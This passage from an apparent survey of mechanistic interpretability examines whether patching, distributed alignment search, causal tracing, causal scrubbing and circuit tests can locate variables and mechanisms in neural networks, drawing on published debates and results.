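*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The direction (1, 0) is causally disconnected, meaning that it distinguishes the prompts but cannot affect the output. The direction (0, 1) is dormant because it can affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along either one alone doesn't change the output. The diagonal combines them, so the difference along the disconnected direction sets the size of the patch, and part of the patch changes the activation along the dormant direction.

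The MLP layers of a transformer contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values and projects them down to 768 before adding them to the residual stream. The hidden activation space therefore has a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions in which changes have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in indirect object identification. Their target variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. The S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the Name Mover Heads in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but the original study of the circuit found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after the layer, then tested both on sentences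 with new names, objects and templates. A successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the drop in the logit difference between the two names as a share of its original value, so a 100% drop means the names tie on average.

| What the patch replaces | Drop in logit difference | Patches after which the model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
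| Direction learned in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction learned in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, while patching just one direction in it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on the direction's disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

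They expect such directions in any MLP layer that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The layer takes the residual stream as input, so its hidden activations change with the variable, including along disconnected directions. Some other direction in the layer will write to the part of the residual stream that the later component depends on. Both can be true even if the layer has learned nothing about the task.

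Makelov and colleagues present the residual-stream direction as a success, and they support it with more than the patch score. Removing its disconnected part, which they defined here as whatever the three Name Movers cannot take in, barely weakened its effect. They also computed, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, versus about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition Heads write to the learned direction, as the known circuit predicts. The site also helps, because earlier components can influence the last token's later layers only through its residual stream. They therefore recommend running DAS at such bottlenecks and checking the result with evidence beyond the change in output.

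### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the measurements but reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that inputs can make the activations at a site vary partly along directions that later layers ignore. Even a faithful representation can therefore have a disconnected part, so removing that part is not a fair test.

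They illustrate this with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. Both sides agree that the third number carries the input. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that raises the output only to 1.8. The direction keeps only 20% of its effect, so it looks like an illusion.

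The effect is only 20% because the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45, whereas the formula for patching assumes a length of 1. Patching along the rescaled vector gives hidden numbers of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. The test cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, with or without rescaling. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also keeps its full effect after rescaling, and it keeps 40% without it.

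The toy network also shows why both descriptions can be right. When its activation is measured along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the perpendicular (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and the third number, the network computes x − x + x. In this description, it holds three copies of the input, two of which cancel out. Patching one of the cancelling copies shows something true about the network that can't be seen by patching the whole activation.

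Wu and colleagues have two further objections to the experiments:

- The MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they would report as a failure to find the variable. A large drop in the logit difference need not change any answers. If the two names have probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, a patch that moves them to 0.5025 and 0.4975 halves the logit difference.
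- In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that switch a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to learn "return the source's answer" and might work for no other pair.

In their own runs, DAS reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. A researcher who compared the two sites by accuracy would have correctly chosen the residual stream.

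Makelov and colleagues anticipated the point about accuracy. They argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. They concede that they can't rule out cancelling signals in any particular MLP layer, but they find it implausible that every layer between two communicating components contains such signals. They also assume that heads and MLP layers are the right units of explanation. The distinction between real and illusory directions becomes much weaker if activations from different components can be mixed freely.

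The random-weights experiment is the strongest evidence that a successful patch can create the effect it reports. Training never shaped those weights, so the patch's success can't show that the layer learned to represent the position of a name. The experiment doesn't rule out cancelling signals in the trained layer, though, and whether they exist is still an open question.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

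The residual-stream direction in the table has a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen and how common it is. Let Δ = s − b be the difference between the two activations, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, halfway between them. To first order, meaning that the output responds to small changes in a straight line, patching along d has the effect

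e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. If patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, patching one direction can have an effect of 3 as long as the effects of the others add up to −2. In the earlier example with (1, 0) and (−1, 0), patching along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1, patching along (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1, and patching the whole activation has an effect of 0.

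How far one direction can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between w and Δ:

largest effect / whole effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 if w and Δ point the same way and 1.5 if the angle between them is 60°. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last token's final residual stream, which gives a ratio of 3.3. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between w and Δ. It mixes what the prompts change with what the output responds to, much as the illusory direction does.

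DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective, cross-entropy, rewards a higher probability for the source's answer until that probability is close to 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They again used the last token's final residual stream, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. With cross-entropy, the learned direction exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and the median for each model was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When they trained from the same starting directions with an objective that penalised any distance from the whole-state effect, the median result was within 3% of that effect.

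A direction trained to hit a target unsurprisingly comes close to it. But both results came from the same site and data, so the size of a learned effect mostly reflects the target set in training. An untrained direction can also have a larger effect than whole-state patching. Inside the network, patching along the average difference between the two classes had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between these two, also computed without training, had 2.11 times the effect.

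An excess could also be genuine. If two prompts differ in two properties, and a site passes on both with effects of 3 and −2, a direction that isolates the first property should have an effect of 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on subject-verb agreement. Their original prompt pairs changed the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". With new pairs that changed only the number, the median excess was about the same. This rules out the change of noun as the explanation, but other features that accompany the plural could still explain the excess.

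In the six smallest models, they also compared the two kinds of patch at 18,221 sites throughout the network. Patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of them. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review that contains the word "cherished". At layer 10, patching the whole activation at this word had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while patching the DAS direction had 86%. When the researchers froze the later attention patterns at their values in the base run, the 86% fell to 9%, so the learned direction had worked mainly by changing where later heads attend.

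### The CausalGym ranking and a reporting check

These results change how to interpret some published comparisons. CausalGym is a benchmark that ranks methods for locating variables by how far their patches shift the model's answer on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS ranks first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source prompts, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 published comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600.

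With the code corrected, probes and differences of averages scored close to whole-state patching on the 19 tasks, and DAS still scored above it. Tanyel and Ayvaz then measured whole-state patching at the sites where DAS scored best. DAS's margin over whole-state patching at those sites accounted for its whole lead, so DAS had not found better places in the network. Some of CausalGym's conclusions still hold. For example, the route CausalGym describes for words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence, also appears with whole-state patching.

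Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Measure it both alone and as the effect that the site adds when patched together with another part of the sentence at the same layer, and use the larger value.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
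3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend freezing the attention patterns each time to see how much of the effect depends on them. The table shows this check applied to the film review. An effect of 1 equals the effect of replacing the entire input.

| Site | DAS direction | Whole-state reference | Ratio |
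|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| Last token, final residual stream | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | not defined |

The last row is an example of step 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 such sites in the six models. Most of the effects were small, with a median of 0.04, and freezing attention removed three quarters of their sum. Tanyel and Ayvaz liken these effects to the ones that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls pernicious, in which an intervention activates hidden pathways.

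The check does not settle the argument between Makelov and Wu. It flags the MLP direction, since patching the whole MLP had no positive effect. But the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues validated in several other ways, also has an excess effect. And in the toy network, the "illusory" direction has exactly the effect of the whole activation, so it would pass. The check measures the effect of changing the whole activation, so determining whether a direction carries the variable requires other evidence, such as which components write to it. The reference also has the weaknesses of any whole-state patch, including the interaction effects described earlier, which can hide a component that matters.

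### Locating a fact and editing it

Editing experiments raise the same question on a larger scale. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) claims that middle MLP layers store GPT-2 XL's facts, based on causal tracing, the noise-based form of patching described earlier. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the name's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

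Meng and colleagues tested their claim with ROME, a method for rewriting individual facts in a model. ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a stored vector for each subject. It finds a vector that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle, then adds a small correction to W so that the layer returns this vector for that subject. On a standard test of such edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. They took this success as support for their claim.

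If the claim is right, editing a fact should work best in the layers where tracing locates it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that the model GPT-J knows. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that people normally edit, but ROME could still change them. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

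Those two percentages are less informative than they look because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. The better evidence comes from other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation there, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most clearly related to editing success when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task designed to resemble tracing. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer.

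Makelov and colleagues propose an explanation for this gap. They show that a ROME edit has almost the same effect as an intervention on a single direction of the MLP's hidden activation. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction in GPT-2 XL, the intervention lost almost all of its effect. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. The edit still serves its purpose of changing the model, but its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

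Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B and uses them to choose layers 3 to 10. It also edits the same 1,000 facts in eight ranges of layers and compares the results, which is a more direct test of where editing works.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a similar test for truthfulness. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then added a "truthful" direction to their outputs. Wang and Veitch first confirmed that this made the model's answers more truthful, and that doing the same at 16 random heads worked much less well. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the selected heads matter.

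The comparison was unfair to the random heads, because each edit was derived from the same activations used to select heads by probing. Where a probe has low accuracy, the direction is mostly noise. Wang and Veitch therefore used gradient descent to find the best possible edit at each set of heads. The optimised edit worked about as well at the selected heads as fine-tuning the whole model, and it often worked just as well at random sets of 16 heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 were as effective as full fine-tuning, though none had high probe accuracy.

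The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be somewhat related to the information stored in the model. The study covers only one behaviour in one model, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't by itself locate a behaviour.

Much of the confusion comes from using one word, "localised", for several hypotheses that need different experiments:

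| Hypothesis | Experiment that tests it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention at this site can change the behaviour. | A learned direction or an optimised edit at the site | No intervention there works. |
| The site passes on something that differs between the two prompts. | Whole-state patching, in both directions | The output doesn't change. |
| This direction carries the variable. | A patch along the direction, plus a study of which components write to it and depend on it | The components that handle the variable neither write to the direction nor depend on it. |
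| The behaviour depends on this site more than on others. | Equally well optimised edits at random sites | Random sites work as well. |
| Tracing shows which layer to edit for a given fact. | A fact-by-fact comparison of tracing and editing | Edits succeed regardless of the tracing effect. |

The first hypothesis is enough for someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour, but monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads requires a much stronger one. Wang and Veitch point out that those heads would have to be necessary for the behaviour, since otherwise a change elsewhere in the network could make the model untruthful without the monitor detecting it.

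## How is a complete mechanism tested, and can rival mechanisms pass the same test?

Most of the hypotheses so far concern one site or one direction. A hypothesis about a complete mechanism specifies every step from the input to the output, so it predicts the results of many interventions, and any one of those results could refute it. Even so, researchers who have searched small networks exhaustively have usually found several incompatible mechanisms that pass these tests.

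### Causal abstraction

To test a mechanism by causal abstraction, a researcher writes it as a small program, assigns each of the program's variables to a site in the network, and checks that changing the variable and changing the site have the same effect. In a common test task, a network receives four objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One program for this is:

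left = (object 1 equals object 2)
right = (object 3 equals object 4)
answer = "yes" if left equals right, otherwise "no"

Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain site stores the variable "left". The researcher picks a base input, such as A A B C, for which left is true, right is false and the answer is "no". In a source input, such as D E F F, left is false. If the program runs on the base input with left set to this value, both variables are false and its answer becomes "yes". The researcher then patches the site's activation from the source run into the base run. The swap counts as correct if the network's answer also becomes "yes". The share of correct swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which researchers also use for distributed alignment search.

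A rival program might use the same site to store a copy of object 1 and do all the comparing in later layers. It also predicts "yes" for this swap, because D doesn't match A. The two programs' predictions differ when the source is D D F G. Left is true for this source, as it is for the base input, so the first program predicts that the answer stays "no". The rival still predicts "yes", because the swap still replaces object 1 with D, which doesn't match A.

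Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) should be compared with a baseline, because a site with no influence on the output can still score well. If only one swap in five should change the answer, such a site scores 0.8. Researchers can avoid this inflation by reporting the score separately for swaps that should change the answer.

### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It tests a different kind of prediction, that a replacement should make no difference if the variable has the same value on both inputs. To scrub the run on A A B C under the first program, a researcher makes three kinds of replacement:

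- The activation at the site for "left" comes from another input for which left is true, such as D D F G.
- The activation at the site for "right" comes from another input for which right is false, such as H H K L.
- Every activation that plays no part in the hypothesis comes from a random input.

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, so the activations that feed each site also come from different inputs wherever the hypothesis allows it. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. The usual score compares three values of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises:

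loss recovered = (random − scrubbed) / (random − original)

The random loss is the loss when the network's answers are paired with the wrong inputs. If the random loss is 1.2, the original loss 0.2 and the scrubbed loss 0.4, the hypothesis recovers (1.2 − 0.4) / (1.2 − 0.2), or 80%. Scrubbing can reveal omissions because it replaces the supposedly irrelevant activations. If the network also relies on something outside the program, scrubbing destroys it and performance falls, whereas an ordinary swap at one site leaves it in place.

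Causal scrubbing uses the program only to decide which inputs are interchangeable at each site, so it can't distinguish between two programs that group the inputs in the same way. Suppose a component sorts a list. One hypothesis is that it repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, and another is that it merges sorted halves. If neither hypothesis assigns the intermediate steps to separate sites, two lists are interchangeable under both hypotheses whenever they have the same sorted version, so the hypotheses get the same score. To distinguish them, the researcher has to specify where in the component each intermediate result should be.

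A vague hypothesis also passes easily. If the hypothesis is that every detail of the input matters at every site, the researcher can't replace anything, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The score is therefore informative only alongside a description of which replacements the hypothesis allowed.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A circuit specifies which components matter but not what each one computes, so it is a weaker claim than a program. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three ideals for circuits into statistical hypotheses. They ran each circuit by itself by setting every connection outside it to its value on a corrupted prompt.

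- **Equivalence:** The circuit should do the task as well as the full model, so on a random prompt each should have a roughly even chance of outscoring the other. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** Without the circuit, the rest of the model should retain nothing relevant to the task. Its scores across prompts should therefore be statistically independent of the full model's.
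- **Minimality:** Every connection in the circuit should matter. To see what removing a useless connection looks like, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and then removed one of the new connections. Removing a real connection should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals.

They tested six circuits. Two were the known circuits of transformers compiled with Tracr. Researchers had found the other four by studying trained models.

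| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring (next variable name in Python documentation) | failed | failed | passed |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | failed | failed | failed |
| Greater-Than | failed | failed | failed |

The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data contradict that hypothesis. A flawed circuit can therefore pass if the test has too little data, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens in the tests of equivalence and independence. Failing the equivalence test may not mean much either, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 lower than the model on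 every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest passes.

In tests of minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, without making either circuit less faithful to the model. But the circuits are not arbitrary, since both imitated the model significantly better than random subnetworks with 90% of the model's connections.

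Knocking out either of these circuits did more damage than knocking out the whole model, at least when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts. The IOI heads showed the same pattern in the patching experiments described earlier. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues set the activations to zero instead, so they conclude that knockout damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

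### Counting the mechanisms that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

In one search, which began with circuits, the researchers ran every possible subnetwork with everything else removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

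One circuit can have many interpretations, depending on which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off for "on" is 0.25, and AND if it is 0.75. Each choice allows further choices for the neurons in the next layer.

In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started by writing two programs that compute XOR from simpler gates, then looked for sets of neurons that matched the programs' variables with an IIA of 1. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each program, so neither program was the only match, and each matched in more than one place.

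As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with programs. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment with a program, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

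These counts depend on what qualifies as a different explanation. The same program in different neurons counts as a rival, and so does a working circuit with an unnecessary connection added. A subnetwork can compute XOR by itself even if the full network's answer doesn't depend on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every component left out, which would remove some candidates. They report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

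The alignments with programs are harder to dismiss, because each one predicted the result of every swap. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few distinct swaps. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates, so a richer task may reduce the number of valid explanations. Nobody can count the explanations in a large language model this way. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show why it would.

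### Unrestricted alignment maps

The general definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function φ that turns a layer's activation into another list of numbers, with some entries reserved for the program's variables. A variable therefore doesn't have to correspond to particular neurons. To swap a variable, the researcher applies φ, replaces that variable's entries with those from the source run, and applies the inverse of φ to get back an ordinary activation. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a φ that only rotates the activations.

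Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on φ, any program can be aligned perfectly with any network under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
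4. The program's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs. The last condition requires the program and the network to give the same answers without intervention, so "any program" means any program that solves the same task. Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly satisfies the second condition.

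The proof works because φ can act as a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so φ can map that activation to the values of the program's variables in the reserved entries and keep everything else in the spare ones. After a swap, the inverse of φ can return an activation that produces the answer the program predicts. Condition 3 guarantees that such an activation exists. In effect, φ itself runs the program, much as an overly flexible probe can learn the task it is supposed to detect.

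Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. On IOI, they used a program whose single variable records whether the repeated name comes first or second. They trained non-linear maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached near-perfect IIA in every model with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. The maps also aligned the program with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, although less accurately. These networks violate condition 5, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the experiments suggest that the problem occurs in them too.

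The learned maps had low IIA when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences, so they had partly memorised the names. On the task with four objects, no map did better than about 50% for the program that copies object 1. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small, because the network's activations still seemed to contain object 1. A perfect map can therefore exist without being learnable from a limited dataset, and testing on new names or objects is a practical way to guard against memorisation.

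### Linear maps

A linear map can rotate and combine activations, but it can't look up each input separately, so a high score is harder to get and more informative. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, IIA under a linear map rose as the model learned IOI and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A non-linear map with eight layers was close to perfect at every stage, including before training, so its score doesn't show what the model had learned.

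Linear maps can also show where a variable is accessible. In the network that compares four objects, IIA for "left" and "right" fell sharply in the third layer under a linear map but was nearly perfect in all three layers under a non-linear map.

Using only linear maps relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that the network stores each variable in its own linear subspace. If it doesn't, a linear map can miss a variable that the network uses, just as linear probes missed the colour of Othello discs.

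Sutter and colleagues tended to prefer the linear results for IOI but couldn't formally justify this preference. They also found that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how much of a score could have come from the map.

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. The 159 alignments for XOR assigned variables to whole neurons, which is even more restrictive than allowing any direction.

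### Two accounts of the same network

Two teams came to different conclusions about networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five items is one of the 120 ways to arrange them. Each network receives two permutations, x and y, and should output x⋆y, the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn. In the network's one hidden layer, each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, then replaces the sum with 0 if it is negative (an operation called ReLU).

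Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. It is possible to assign a matrix ρ(x) to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for x⋆y. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. The proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. The input weights convert x and y to the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
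2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(x⋆y).
3. The output weights score each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(x⋆y)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z. The trace is largest when z is the right answer.

For the standard representation, this trace is one less than the number of items that x⋆y and z send to the same place. The right answer scores 4, and no other answer scores more than 2.

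Chughtai and colleagues had evidence for their mechanism from every part of the network. In the network they studied most closely, the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores for the 120 answers. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss on test data by 70%. The same two representations accounted for nearly all of the input and output weights. They also reported that they could extract the product matrix from the hidden neurons, and that removing the parts the mechanism relied on destroyed the network's performance.

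In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture on the same task. They proposed that the trained network sorts permutations into blocks called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that send item 5 to place 1, and that each neuron helps test whether x⋆y belongs to a particular coset.

For example, suppose the permutation that acts first sends item 5 to place k, and the second sends the item in place m to place 1. Together they send item 5 to place 1 exactly when k = m. A neuron can test this by assigning the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracting place k's value from place m's. If k and m are both 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If k is 4 and m is 2, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, so item 5 does not go to place 1. If k is 2 and m is 4, the result is −2 − 2 = −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network needs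 another neuron with the signs reversed. Tests for all 25 combinations of item and place identify the combined permutation.

By Stander and colleagues' measure, more than 99.2% of the neurons in 228 networks were concentrated on cosets, most of them to a very high degree. The researchers also changed 128 networks in ways for which their mechanism made clear predictions:

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy |
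|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of the numbers for both permutations | 100% |
| Reverse the sign for only one permutation | 0% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

Reversing both signs should be harmless because a sum of zero stays zero. Using the absolute value should lower the loss, and it did, because negative sums then also count as evidence that the permutation is outside the block.

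Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits their account. If the network counts how many blocks x⋆y and z have in common, its scores will correlate with the trace. For the standard representation, both accounts amount to counting the items that x⋆y and z send to the same place. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is the single number 1 or −1.

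### How a third study settled the dispute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the neurons correctly but missed how they fit together. In the standard representation, each matrix acts on vectors with four entries. Five of these vectors are evenly spaced around the origin, and multiplying them by any of the matrices only shuffles them. The neurons are built from pairs of these five vectors.

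The structure explains both earlier findings. Each neuron's weights come from the matrices of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The weights are also constant within cosets, because permutations in the same coset map a given vector to the same vector. Wu and colleagues proved that neither property implies the other, and that a set of weights with both properties must have the structure they describe.

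They also found how the neurons work together. Let b and b′ be two of the five vectors. The network has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs (b, b′), and all of these neurons use the same additional vector, a. Their combined contribution to the score of answer z, up to scaling, is

−Σ b · ρ(x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹) b′ × ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

The sum runs over all pairs. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹ is the identity, so its matrix under ρ changes nothing and each term contains the product b · b′. This product is largest when b = b′, but then the ReLU factor is 0, so the largest penalties drop out. This explains heuristically why the right answer scores highest, and Wu and colleagues prove that it does for certain representations. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example correspond to the positions of the five vectors along a.

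Another patching or ablation experiment wouldn't have settled whether the coset account was correct. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which that account can't be right, and the effects were in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results were only weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues instead asked how much each explanation could prove about a network's accuracy. Their method has three steps:

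1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each input, calculate by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer, and put an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
3. Count the inputs for which the preference exceeds that limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A researcher could get the exact accuracy by running the network on every input, so an explanation is useful here only if it gives a good guarantee with less computation.

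| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy, 100 networks | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the networks, because it leaves too many weights undetermined. The matrix explanation treats the ReLU step as a black box, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from it either.

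The guarantees averaged 50.4% because about half of the networks had one near 100% and the others had one of 0%. Wu and colleagues saw that many of the networks at 0% departed from the proposed mechanism, for example because the vector a varied between neurons. The 55 networks without such departures had an average guarantee of 91.7%.

The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are the same size, a finding that had puzzled the first team. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons and the other needs at least 100.

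A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof based on that explanation may use needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The dispute therefore left two correct but incomplete descriptions and a fuller one that covers about half of the networks tested. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite the case as a reason for common auditing standards and call the two original accounts partially correct but "incomparable". "Incomparable" is misleading, because Wu and colleagues worked out exactly how the two observations are related.

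### When several mechanisms pass

If several mechanisms pass the same tests, a researcher can still claim what those mechanisms have in common. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons tied to a single representation and constant within cosets. This holds even for the networks whose complete mechanism is unknown.

The researcher should also report which programs they tested, what kind of map they allowed and which programs remain. Others can check and extend a claim such as "Of the four programs we tested, two predict at least 95% of swaps under a linear map, including swaps with new names." This claim doesn't imply that only two programs could pass. Méloux and colleagues could list 56 formulas for XOR because their networks were tiny, and they note that no systematic method exists for choosing candidate programs in general.

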